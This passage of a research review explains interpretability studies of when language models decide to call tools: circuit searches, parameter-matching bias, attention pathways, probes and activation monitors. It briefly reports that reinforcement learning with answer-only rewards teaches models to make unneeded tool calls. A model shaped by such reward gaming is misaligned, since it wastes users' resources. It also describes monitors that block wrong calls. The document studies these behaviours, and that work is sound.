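| Layer 29, head 9 | 4.15 | 1.34 | −2.81 | 21.3% |
| Layer 33, head 29 | 7.91 | 0.62 | −7.29 | 8.5% |
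| Layer 33, head 11 | 3.32 | −0.39 | −3.71 | 2.4% |

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's *direct effect*, measured by direct attribution, from its *total effect*, which is measured by patching and includes the response of later components. The heads in layers 25, 26 and 28 act mainly through later components. For the heads in layers 29 and 33, later components cancel much or all of the direct effect. The paper reports two kinds of cancellation in a model with 7 billion parameters. The first is the backup behaviour described earlier, here between whole attention layers. In the second, late MLP blocks lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less when the attention layers support that token less. The second kind could explain the results for the heads in layer 33, which are followed by few attention layers but three MLP blocks.

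*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures such compensation by subtraction. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers that difference by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The fourth column above is calculated the same way, but its figures are approximate because the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, and a large addition changes the scale for everything else.

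Direct contributions add up to the final gap of about 7 between execution and analysis requests. Head 29 in layer 33 contributes more than that by itself, so other components must partly cancel it out. A large direct contribution is good evidence that a head helps write the call token, but weak evidence that the decision would change without that head. Of the three heads that attend to the format template, only the one in layer 29 has a sizeable effect on its own. Patching all three together would show whether they matter as a group.

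### Looking for a small circuit

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. If a small circuit determined whether the model calls a tool, researchers could study it in isolation. Gong and colleagues looked for such a circuit with the two automated searches mentioned earlier.

The researchers ran the first method, ACDC from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), on four sizes of Qwen3. ACDC starts at the output and tests each incoming connection by replacing its value with the one from the other prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC discards the connection. It then repeats this for the components at the other end of the remaining connections, working back towards the input.

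| Model | Components found | Score recovered by inserting them | Score recovered by a random set of equal size | Score lost by replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 99% | 88% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 100% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 96% | 41% |

Random sets recover most of the score in all four models, as the second column of percentages shows, which rules out the simplest interpretation of the first column. This is partly because each inserted output comes from a finished execution run and so already reflects the effects of earlier components. Even so, 98% for Qwen3-8B is surprisingly high, because the most effective single MLP block raises the logit by only 1.74 of a gap of about 7, and most components raise it far less. Gong and colleagues specify only that the random sets match the core in size, so the result may depend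 on which components were eligible for the random sets or on how the score behaves near its maximum.

The last column gives better evidence that the selected components matter, and its values fall steadily as models get larger. Replacing about the same number of components removes nearly the whole score in the smallest model and less than half in the largest. Larger models may spread the decision over more components. They also have more components in total, so 18 or 20 is a smaller share.

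The second search, EAP-IG, ranks connections by a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. The table shows how much of the score the top-ranked connections recovered on their own.

| Connections retained | Components involved | Score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 229 | −1% |
| 10,000 | 553 | 28% |
| 30,000 | 805 | 47% |
| 50,000 | 937 | 61% |
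| 100,000 | 1,075 | 81% |

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads and 36 MLP blocks, so the 1,075 components in the largest graph are about nine tenths of the total. A different ranking might need fewer connections, but these results don't support the idea of a small circuit for calling tools.

Finding many sets that work is not unusual. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from the previous one. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each answered every test prompt correctly with the rest of the network switched off. But when they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though nearly all of the second was still there. The other remaining connections apparently interfered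 with it.

This resembles the ACDC result for Qwen3-8B, where other sets of components can restore the call but replacing the selected set still does damage. A component can matter in the full network even if a smaller network can work without it in many ways. A circuit found this way is therefore one working subset of the model, and a search on other prompts could return a different one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that searches can return different circuits even for differently worded versions of the same task.

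In Qwen3-8B, the call state is compact enough that changing one coordinate of one vector at layer 24 switches the decision on the paired prompts. Hundreds of components help to set that coordinate or act on it later. Every component at the prediction position adds its output to the same residual stream, so many small contributions can combine into one large difference. A researcher can therefore control the call at layer 24 without knowing which components produced the state, but explaining why a particular request led to that state still requires tracing the components that contributed to it.

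## Tool relevance against matching parameters

When `submit_review` was its only tool, Qwen3-8B still opened a call on 34% of requests to write a function. The model may depend less on what a tool does than on whether the request contains details that fit the tool's parameters. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) tested this idea with tools that fit a request's details but not its purpose.

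In the main example, a user asks whether "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool checks for sales on the Nintendo Switch store and has two parameters, `game_title` and `region`. The model should reply that it can't check the PlayStation Store. Instead, it calls the tool with the game's title and "Canada". The call is well formed, so the developer's software would probably run it and return an answer about the wrong store. The same mistake could cost money if a user asks for a refund and the only tool transfers funds.

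### Separating purpose from parameters

A tool is *semantically irrelevant* to a request if its function doesn't help with the user's goal. *Structural alignment* concerns only the details. With $A_q$ for the details in request $q$ and $P_t$ for the parameters of tool $t$, the two are aligned if every detail fits exactly one parameter and no parameter is left over:

$$b_{t,q} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_q \cong P_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

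In the example, the title fits `game_title` and "Canadian" fits `region`, so $b_{t,q} = 1$. "PlayStation" doesn't count as a detail here because it belongs to the goal. Liu and colleagues use the term *structural alignment bias* for a model's tendency to call an irrelevant tool because the details fit its parameters.

Earlier tests of irrelevant tools mostly paired each request with a random tool. A question about a video game might come with a mortgage calculator. Neither the tool's purpose nor its parameters fit the request, so a text reply doesn't show which mismatch the model responded to.

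To separate tool relevance from parameter matching, Liu and colleagues built a dataset called SABEval. They took tools from existing benchmarks and replaced each tool's subject with a placeholder. Filling the placeholder with "Nintendo Switch", "PlayStation" or "Xbox", for example, gives sibling tools with identical parameters but different purposes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote requests that name one sibling's subject and supply a value for every parameter, and the researchers paired each request with a different sibling. The base set has 5,050 prompts, made from 101 tool templates with 10 sibling pairs per template and 5 requests per pair. Each prompt offers only the mismatched tool, so any call is an error.

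Four further versions add one to four parameters to every tool and matching details to the requests. The tests covered three Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode and two models that other developers fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the rate of wrong calls.

| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | One parameter and detail added | Four parameters and details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
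| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 60.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 53.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 54.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% |

With sibling tools, four of the five models make a wrong call on at least a third of requests. A test with random tools would not show this weakness, because all five models recognise those tools as irrelevant almost perfectly. The last column is less representative of ordinary use because its requests contain five to eight details each, probably more than most people would put in one question.

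Liu and colleagues use the same first-token test as Gong and colleagues, but they also read the full replies on the base set and found no call to a tool that the prompt didn't offer. This finding makes it somewhat less likely that Qwen3-8B was about to name a missing `write_file` function in the `submit_review` test, although the prompts were different.

Thinking mode reduces wrong calls but doesn't eliminate them. On a small sample with one added parameter, it lowered the rate of wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Larger models aren't necessarily better. On the full set with one added parameter, Qwen3-32B made wrong calls on 62.2% of requests, more than any smaller Qwen3 model.

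### Editing one parameter

The tools in the first two columns of the table differ in topic as well as structural alignment. The Nintendo tool is about video games, like the request, while a random tool is usually about something else. The rise from nearly 0% to 34% for Qwen3-8B could therefore come from the shared topic.

Liu and colleagues addressed this by editing one parameter while keeping the request and the tool's purpose the same. In the example, they could replace `region` with `include_dlc` (whether to include downloadable extras), so that no parameter accepts "Canadian" and the request gives no value for `include_dlc`. They could also remove `region`, or keep it and add `include_dlc`. They made these edits on the set with one added parameter.

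| Model | No edit | Parameter added | Parameter removed | Parameter substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 52.9% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 46.2% | 26.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% | 50.2% | 35.3% | 29.9% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 54.7% | 30.1% | 35.5% | 28.4% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 18.5% | 2.7% | 8.2% | 3.2% |

Substituting one parameter removes more than half of Qwen3-8B's wrong calls. The tool is equally useless before and after each edit, so the drop must come from the parameters. This is good evidence that matching parameters cause many of the wrong calls.

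They don't cause all of them, though. Qwen3-8B still calls the edited tool on 23.2% of requests, against 0.04% for a random tool. The edited tool still shares the request's topic, and its other parameters usually still fit. Both probably encourage a call. Structural alignment is defined as all or nothing, but the models' behaviour changes gradually with the number of details that fit.

Adding a parameter that the user gave no value for has little effect on the Qwen3 models and a large effect on ToolACE and Watt-Tool. This may be largely because the default instructions for ToolACE and Watt-Tool tell the model to point out when a question lacks a required parameter, while Qwen3's don't.

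Similar wording alone does not seem to explain the wrong calls, although a tool whose parameters match a request also tends to use similar words. To test this, the researchers moved parameters out of the schema and wrote the user's values into the tool's description. For example, a tool that recommends sandals and has a parameter for gender became a tool that recommends male sandals. With four parameters moved, a standard measure of similarity between tool and request rose from 52 to 63 on a scale of 100. If similar wording alone caused the wrong calls, Qwen3-8B's rate of them should have risen too, but it fell from 83.1% to 57.1%.

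Details that match a tool's description also seem to encourage calls, though less than details that match a parameter. After these four moves, the tools have as many parameters left as in the base set, yet Qwen3-8B's rate is still higher than the base set's 34.3%.

### Contrastive Attention Attribution

Liu and colleagues developed Contrastive Attention Attribution to find out how the models arrive at these calls. The method measures how much the decision depends on attention from one part of the prompt to another. The attention weight $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ determines how much information attention head $h$ takes from position $j$ when it gathers information for position $i$.

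The method first needs a score for the decision. The researchers compare the call token with the tokens that usually open a refusal, which for Qwen3 are "The", "I", "None" and "It":

$$m_{\text{str}}(x) = \log P(w_{\text{call}}\mid x) - \max_{w\in R}\log P(w\mid x) \qquad\qquad m_{\text{sem}}(x) = -m_{\text{str}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $w_{\text{call}}$ is the call token and $R$ is the set of refusal tokens. A higher $m_{\text{str}}$ favours a call and a higher $m_{\text{sem}}$ favours a refusal. The score is a difference between logits, which suits attribution patching better than a probability would.

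The importance of one attention weight is the change in the score when the researcher sets that weight to zero:

$$I(m,\alpha^h_{i,j},x) = m(x) - m(x \mid \alpha^h_{i,j}=0) \approx \alpha^h_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial \alpha^h_{i,j}}$$

The approximation on the right is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value.

Prompts vary in length, so a weight between two particular positions in one prompt has no exact counterpart in another. The researchers therefore divide each prompt into spans, such as the tool schema, the format template, the user's request and the empty reasoning block at the end. For a dataset $D$, they add up the importance of all weights from span $s'$ to span $s$ and average over the prompts:

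$$\hat I^{\,h}_{s,s'}(m,D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{i\in s}\;\sum_{j\in s'} I(m,\alpha^h_{i,j},x)$$

Each result describes a *connection*, meaning one head's attention from one span to another. Using spans also allows comparisons between prompts that don't match token by token because they contain different tools.

Many connections matter for almost any tool call. To find those that respond to relevance or to matching parameters, the researchers subtract each connection's score on a counterfactual set $D^*$, where the tool is different:

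$$Z^h_{s,s'}(m,D) = \frac{\max\!\left(\hat I^{\,h}_{s,s'}(m,D),\,0\right)}{\max_{h',u,u'}\hat I^{\,h'}_{u,u'}(m,D)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CIS}^h_{s,s'} = Z^h_{s,s'}(m,D) - Z^h_{s,s'}(m,D^*)$$

The first formula discards negative values and scales the largest to 1. The second gives the *contrastive importance score*. Suppose one connection scores 0.8 on the original prompts and 0.7 on the counterfactual ones, while another scores 0.5 and 0.1. The second connection ranks higher (0.4 against 0.1) because changing the tool affects its importance more.

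Liu and colleagues applied this to two contrasts, with 500 prompts each:

| Pathway | Original prompts | Counterfactual prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Wrong tool; the model refuses | Right tool; the model calls it | $m_{\text{sem}}$ |
| Structural | Wrong tool with matching parameters; the model calls it | One parameter substituted; the model refuses | $m_{\text{str}}$ |

The pathway for each contrast consists of the highest-scoring connections, up to 2% of the number of attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, this gives two pathways of 23 connections each.

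The method does not fully justify the names "semantic" and "structural". The decision changes along with the tool in both contrasts, so a connection that helps produce refusals in general would score well in the first contrast even if it had nothing to do with relevance. One check would be whether the semantic pathway also supports refusals when the tool is relevant but the user has left out a required detail.

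### What the two pathways do

In all five models, information about the tool flows mainly to the positions of the user's request and from there to the end of the prompt. The schema comes before the request, so attention heads at the request can attend to it and compare the two. In Qwen3-8B, the semantic pathway is densest at the request, while the structural pathway has strong attention from the end of the prompt to the format template. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the template biases Qwen3 towards calling the tool when the parameters match.

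The other two Qwen3 models show the same pattern, but the structural pathways in ToolACE and Watt-Tool aren't concentrated on the format template. ToolACE's semantic pathway relies heavily on the instruction to point out when no function can be used. The link between the format template and wrong calls may therefore be specific to Qwen3 or to its default prompt.

The researchers then multiplied the attention weights in one pathway by a factor $\rho$ and left the rest of the model unchanged. A factor of 0 switches the pathway off, and 1 leaves it as it is. They did this on 500 prompts with tools that they had not used to find the pathways. The table gives Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls.

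| Factor | Semantic pathway scaled | Structural pathway scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 37% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 84% |
| 2 | 0% | 95% |

Strengthening the semantic pathway reduces wrong calls, and strengthening the structural pathway increases them. Weakening either pathway has the opposite effect. Unlike the attribution scores, these are measured effects. Liu and colleagues don't report a control with random connections, but a general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce such smooth changes in opposite directions.

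The pathways' strength also varies with the model's decisions. The researchers switched off small groups of connections and compared prompts that led to a wrong call with prompts that led to a refusal. On the wrong-call prompts, the semantic connections had less effect and the structural ones had more. Adding matching parameters also shifted the balance toward the structural pathway. The researchers conclude that the relative strength of the two pathways determines the decision. The scaling results show that it can do so, but the 46 connections may leave out other attention heads that matter, and the method doesn't examine MLP blocks.

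### Rebalancing the pathways

A developer could use the same scaling to reduce wrong calls. Liu and colleagues strengthened the semantic pathway while weakening the structural one. They chose the two scaling factors that minimised the sum of wrong calls with irrelevant tools and missed calls with the right tool on a validation set. They compared this with adding the sentence "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the instructions.

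They also ran ACEBench to check for damage to ordinary tool use. In this benchmark, the model must choose the right tool, or several at once, and fill in the arguments. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on tools that were not used in the search for pathways and factors, so the first figure differs slightly from the 34.3% above.

| Method | Wrong calls, base set | Wrong calls, four parameters added | ACEBench, single call | ACEBench, parallel calls |
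|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.4% | 82.4% | 71% | 62% |
| Added instruction | 19.9% | 66.2% | 72% | 66% |
| Rebalanced pathways | 4.3% | 11.1% | 67% | 66% |

Rebalancing removes about six in seven wrong calls on both sets. Its effect on ACEBench is less clear, since accuracy falls by four points for single calls and rises by four for parallel calls. Across the five models, average accuracy falls from 75.6% to 74.0% for single calls and rises from 68.2% to 68.8% for parallel calls, so any general loss seems small.

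Rebalancing lowers the rate of wrong calls by an average of 45.6 percentage points across all models and all versions of SABEval, and the added instruction lowers it by 11.2. This comparison slightly understates the instruction's effect, because the default prompts of ToolACE and Watt-Tool already contain nearly the same sentence. For the three Qwen3 models alone, the average reductions are 53.2 points with rebalancing and 18.6 with the instruction. Rebalancing still works far better, but the instruction takes only a line of text and needs no access to the model's internals.

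Including an example in the prompt can increase wrong tool calls. When the researchers showed Qwen3-8B one complete case of a correct refusal, including the tool's schema, its rate of wrong calls on the base set rose from 30.4% to 63.7%. When they described the same case in ordinary language instead, the rate was 30.5%. They suggest that another full schema strengthens the bias.

Fine-tuning the model on SABEval reduced wrong calls further than rebalancing did, to 1.4% on the base set and 4.4% with four parameters added. Liu and colleagues prefer rebalancing because it needs no retraining, lets a developer adjust its strength and comes with an explanation of why it works. They don't report ACEBench results for the fine-tuned model, so it isn't clear which method better preserves ordinary tool use.

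Neither benchmark tests the cases where rebalancing seems most likely to cause missed calls. In SABEval, the request always names its subject explicitly, and the right tool has that subject in its name. A user might ask about "my Switch" when the only tool has a vague description like "console store lookup". A model with a stronger semantic pathway might not call that tool even though it would help.

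All of these experiments cover single-turn requests. In a longer conversation, earlier calls and their results could affect both pathways, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also don't know whether the bias comes from general pre-training or from later training on tool use. The two fine-tuned models, Watt-Tool and ToolACE, both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and have nearly the same default instructions, yet Watt-Tool makes wrong calls on 10.5% of the base set and ToolACE on 40.7%. This suggests that later training can greatly change the size of the bias, whatever its origin.

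### Two accounts of Qwen3-8B

Gong and colleagues independently found that attention to the format template promotes calls in Qwen3-8B. The three heads that contribute much of the call token's logit attend more to the template when the model is about to call. Both groups used the model's default prompt in non-thinking mode, so they studied the same template.

But they probably identified different heads. The structural connections that Liu and colleagues show for Qwen3-8B end by layer 23, while the three heads are in layers 29 and 33. Attention to the template might matter twice, first while the model forms the call state found at layer 24 and again when later layers turn that state into a token. The methods could also explain the difference, since Contrastive Attention Attribution keeps only the connections whose importance changes most with the tool.

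Gong and colleagues emphasize a default tendency to call tools, which some requests suppress, while Liu and colleagues emphasize competition between two pathways. Switching off the semantic pathway makes Qwen3-8B call the wrong tool every time, as expected if refusing requires suppression. But switching off the structural pathway reduces wrong calls from 53% to 10%, so on these prompts even the tendency to call a tool depends on active support from attention.

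The two mechanisms could easily be parts of one process. Attention heads in the middle layers might compare the request with the tool, the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 might turn the result into the call state, and the later heads might write the call token. Scaling Liu and colleagues' pathways and measuring how far the state at layer 24 moves along the tool-call vector would test this. If the decisions changed but the state hardly moved, the pathways would have to affect the call by some other route.

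## Whether the model knows that it needs a tool

A model can call a relevant tool when it doesn't need to, as with the web search for the year of the Moon landing. Saying that such a model doesn't know what it knows could mean several things. The model may or may not be able to answer without the tool, which a researcher can test by taking the tool away. Its activations may or may not carry information about that ability, which a probe can test. Even if they do, the call decision may not depend on that information, which a researcher can test by changing the information and checking whether the decision changes.

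Most of the evidence so far comes from reading the model's activations. When researchers have intervened, they have often changed the text of the reply or the model's training rather than its activations.

### Tasks with and without a need for a tool

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool, which has 18 environments, each a family of tasks with its own working tools. Tasks have one step in 15 environments and three steps in the other three, where each step after the first uses the previous result. The environments are split equally among the three sources of need described earlier: large calculations, missing facts and long procedures. Each environment has three levels of difficulty.

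| Source of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large calculation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | The product of an 11-digit and a 12-digit number, minus a third number |
| Missing fact | The capital of France | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty |
| Long procedure | The output of `print(len('hello'))` | The sum of the squares from 1 to 5, written as Python code | The number of steps in a loop that runs 111 times |

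The difficulty level reflects the designers' expectation, while the label for need depends, as before, on whether the model fails without tools. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models average 69.4% accuracy on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. But Qwen3-1.7B solves only 37.0% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solves 82.8%.

When tools are available and the instructions don't discourage their use, the models call them freely. Llama-3.3-70B makes 1,482 calls on 750 easy one-step tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of easy tasks without tools.

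### Reading the need before the reply begins

Sun and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict from the models' activations whether a task needs a tool. The probe's input was the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, concatenated across all layers. They trained the probe on 900 one-step tasks and tested it on another 2,250.

The AUC ranges from 0.894 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.957 for Qwen3-14B. Even 90 training examples give an AUC above 0.81 in every model.

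The probe's accuracy is more informative for some models than for others. For Qwen3-14B, the probe is right on 89.2% of tasks, while always giving the same answer would be right on about half. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe is right on 84.7%, but always predicting that the model needs a tool would be right on about 77%, because the model fails that share of the benchmark's tasks without tools.

A high AUC doesn't show that the model assesses its own ability. Many hard tasks contain enormous numbers or invented names, which the activations must partly encode because the model has just processed them. A probe could learn that such requests usually fail. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still reach an AUC of 0.83 to 0.96 within a single difficulty level. But each level mixes environments, so a probe might learn that a given model is bad at computing hashes and good at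 naming capitals.

To test whether the probes generalise, the researchers trained them on three of the five one-step environments for each source of need. Using these probes to control tool calls worked about as well as using probes trained on the full training set. However, the researchers tested on all five environments, including the three used for training, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new environments alone. It would also be useful to check whether a model's probe predicts that model's failures better than it predicts another model's failures on the same tasks.

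Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. They find the Llama models especially striking. When prompted to reason about its need for a tool before acting, Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped calling tools and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, even though a probe can read the need from its activations with an AUC of 0.927. But they also report that the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then didn't write a valid call. This looks more like a problem with the call format than a failure to express what the model knows.

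### Putting a sentence in the model's mouth

Sun and colleagues use the probe in a method called Probe and Prefill, which intervenes on the text:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the probe turns the activations at the last position into a probability that the task needs a tool.
2. The developer's software compares this probability with a chosen threshold.
3. Below the threshold, the software starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Above it, the reply starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
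4. The model continues from that sentence and can still do the opposite.

The table compares this with changes to the instructions, averaged over the six models. The baseline is the model with neutral instructions, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Method | Calls saved per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use tools only if necessary | 0.06 | −1.0 |
| Instruction that tools are expensive | 0.46 | −8.4 |
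| Same instruction, with reasoning before acting | 1.00 | −19.7 |
| Probe and Prefill | 0.48 | −1.7 |

Probe and Prefill cuts calls by 38% and lowers accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. An instruction that cuts about as many calls lowers accuracy five times as much, because it also discourages calls on hard tasks. The effect of Probe and Prefill on accuracy varies by model, from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. For Qwen3-14B, calls fall from 2,211 to 1,227 and accuracy only from 93.7% to 92.4%. On Search-o1, a set of tasks that require web searches, the method cuts searches by up to 56% without losing accuracy.

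These results show that the probe's predictions are useful, but not that the direction found by the probe drives the call decision. The model responds to a sentence in its own reply, and the effect would have been the same if a person had made the predictions and typed the sentences. To test the direction itself, a researcher would have to add it to the activations or subtract it from them without changing the text, as Gong and colleagues did with the tool-call vector. Sun and colleagues deliberately left the activations unchanged, which makes their method compatible with any software that runs the model.

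The method improves Llama-3.3-70B's results, but the improvement can't come mainly from the probe. At a threshold of 0.1, most replies should begin with the sentence in favour of a tool, and at 0.9, most should begin with the sentence against one. Yet the number of calls hardly changes (2,976 and 2,804), and accuracy stays between 88% and 89%, so what the sentence says has little effect. At both thresholds, the model makes about a third fewer calls than the 4,377 it makes without the method, and its accuracy is at least 5 points higher. Perhaps starting the reply with any sentence would have helped.

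The researchers also tried forcing the reply to begin with either a tool call or the box for the final answer. This does control whether Llama-3.3-70B calls the tool, but at a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy falls to 56.0%. When the reply has to begin with the final answer, the model can't write out its working first.

### Unneeded calls on easy arithmetic

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, that models make unneeded calls because they misjudge what they know. They studied behaviour and training but didn't read the models' activations.

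In one experiment, 16 models answered each question in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, eight times without tools. A question counted as simple for a model that got it right at least half the time, and as complex otherwise. The models then answered the questions again with tools available.

| Models | Calls per simple question | Calls per complex question | Accuracy on simple questions, no tools | Same, with tools |
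|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models used through an API | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to reason with tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The average of the three groups is 0.93 calls per simple question. Some models make several calls on one question, so this doesn't mean that models call a tool on 93% of these questions. Individual models range from 0.09 calls per question for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B. More importantly, the models make hardly any more calls on complex questions than on simple ones.

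Tools also seem to lower accuracy on simple questions. Part of this drop is probably due to how the questions were selected. They count as simple because the model did well on them without tools, partly by luck, so it would tend to do worse on a second attempt even without tools. The worst drop, from 88.6% to 39.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, is too large for luck to explain.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected 1,024 answers per question without tools, on GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, and used the share of correct answers as a finer measure of available knowledge. The number of tool calls didn't fall consistently as this share rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it almost always got right, and often made none on questions it almost always got wrong. It made only 0.56 calls per simple question in the first experiment, so the number of calls depends a lot on the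 setting.

Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion". To correct it, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers with few tool calls over correct answers with many. Tool use fell by 82.8%, and accuracy rose by 3%. This doesn't show that the model had misjudged its knowledge, because rewarding a model for making fewer calls should reduce them whatever their original cause.

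### Overuse that grows during training

Zeng and colleagues also attribute unneeded tool calls to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that score well. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unneeded call does not lower the reward, and training strengthens the call along with everything else in a correct solution. They report that the number of turns with a tool call rose by up to 65% during training.

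Training with a reward that balanced correctness against efficient tool use reduced tool-call turns by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, while maintaining accuracy. Because the experiment changed the reward itself, it is good evidence that rewards affect tool overuse.

Their comparison between finished models is much weaker evidence. The models trained by reinforcement learning also make 65% more tool calls on simple questions than the general open models (1.42 against 0.86), but this gap comes entirely from ReTool-32B, as the other three average 0.87.

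### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Sun and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both find that whether a model calls a tool corresponds poorly to whether it can do the task without one. Their measurements are compatible, although Sun and colleagues say that models know when they need a tool and Zeng and colleagues say that models misjudge it. Sun and colleagues also find that a probe can read the need for a tool from the model's activations, which Zeng and colleagues didn't examine.

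The explanations conflict. Zeng and colleagues infer from a model's calls that it underestimates its knowledge, but the model would make the same calls if the information were present and later layers ignored it, or if the model had learned that calls carry no penalty. The probing results make it unlikely that the model lacks the information entirely, at least on When2Tool. But "already know" is too strong, because a trained classifier can extract the information and the model may never use it.

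The tasks differ too. The wording of a When2Tool request often shows whether it needs a tool, while two word problems of similar length can differ a lot in difficulty. The most direct comparison would be to train Sun and colleagues' probe to predict Zeng and colleagues' 1,024-answer scores. If the probe failed, the models might lack the information on such problems. If it succeeded, a researcher could change that information in the activations and see whether the tool calls change.

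### A leaning towards calls

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues studied the internals of six models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. On Ross and colleagues' When2Call benchmark, they compared tool calls with replies that ask the user for a missing detail. They left out direct answers and refusals, so "over-calling" in their paper means calling a tool before asking for the missing detail, and has little to do with whether the model could answer without a tool. Qwen3.5-4B is right on 96.0% of questions where it should call a tool, but on only 37.8% of those where it should ask first.

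The researchers first read activations at the last position of the prompt. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the residual stream into features much as a transcoder does for an MLP block. They picked the features most associated with calling and with asking. Five or fewer of these features usually predict the model's choice almost as well as the whole residual stream.

With $m$ for the average activation of the call features minus that of the asking features, they fitted a curve to the model's choices:

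$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta m + \beta_0)}}$$

Qwen3.5-4B calls a tool 89% of the time when the two groups have equal activations. If only the balance between the groups mattered, $\beta_0$ would be zero and this figure would be 50%. The model is equally likely to call or not call at $m = -0.53$. All six models are more likely to call than not when the activations are equal. The researchers conclude that the decision includes a fixed bias towards calling that doesn't depend on the activations.

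The leaning towards a call seems real, since it appears in 34 of 36 tests with differently trained autoencoders. It is less certain that the leaning is a fixed push, because call features could have more influence per unit of activation than asking features. For example, each unit of call-feature activation might raise the log-odds of a call by 3, while each unit of asking-feature activation lowers them by 2. If both averages are 2, the log-odds are 6 − 4 = 2, which favours a call without any fixed term.

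The pretrained version of Qwen3.5-4B already leans toward calling a tool, and does so 96% of the time when the activations are equal. Later training lowered the overall call rate from 65.9% to 59.2%. Rewards can therefore increase overuse without being its only source. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the questions where it should ask rose from 36.3% to 59.3%, but it still leaned toward calling at equal activations. Reasoning apparently overcomes this leaning by strengthening the evidence that something is missing.

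Shi and colleagues also added a vector to the models' activations to shift the balance towards asking, and calculated its length from the fitted offset. Accuracy on the questions where the model should ask rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, though overall accuracy didn't improve in the two Gemma models. These results show that the directions affect the choice between calling and asking. They provide little evidence about whether there is a fixed push, because a vector that favours asking should reduce calls with or without one. In a test on another benchmark, with 100 questions and four models, an ordinary average-difference vector did almost as well as theirs (82.8% overall accuracy against 83.8%).

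### Monitors that watch for mistakes

A developer might use activations to catch mistakes even without knowing what causes a model to call a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a monitor for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B that predicts, before each step of a longer task, whether the step requires a tool. They counted a step as requiring a tool if the dataset's recorded solution calls one there, whether or not the model could have done the step without it.

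Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, use a monitor that reads the model's last-layer activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing symbol as the model writes a call. The monitor predicts whether the call is wrong, meaning its function or arguments differ from a reference. It can block a wrong call before the software runs it, but it reads the activations too late to provide evidence about the decision to call.

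Both monitors only read activations. The table compares their accuracy with always giving the more common answer, calculated from the published class sizes.

| Monitor | Model | Accuracy | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this step require a tool? | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 51.5% |
| Does this step require a tool? | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 50.9% |
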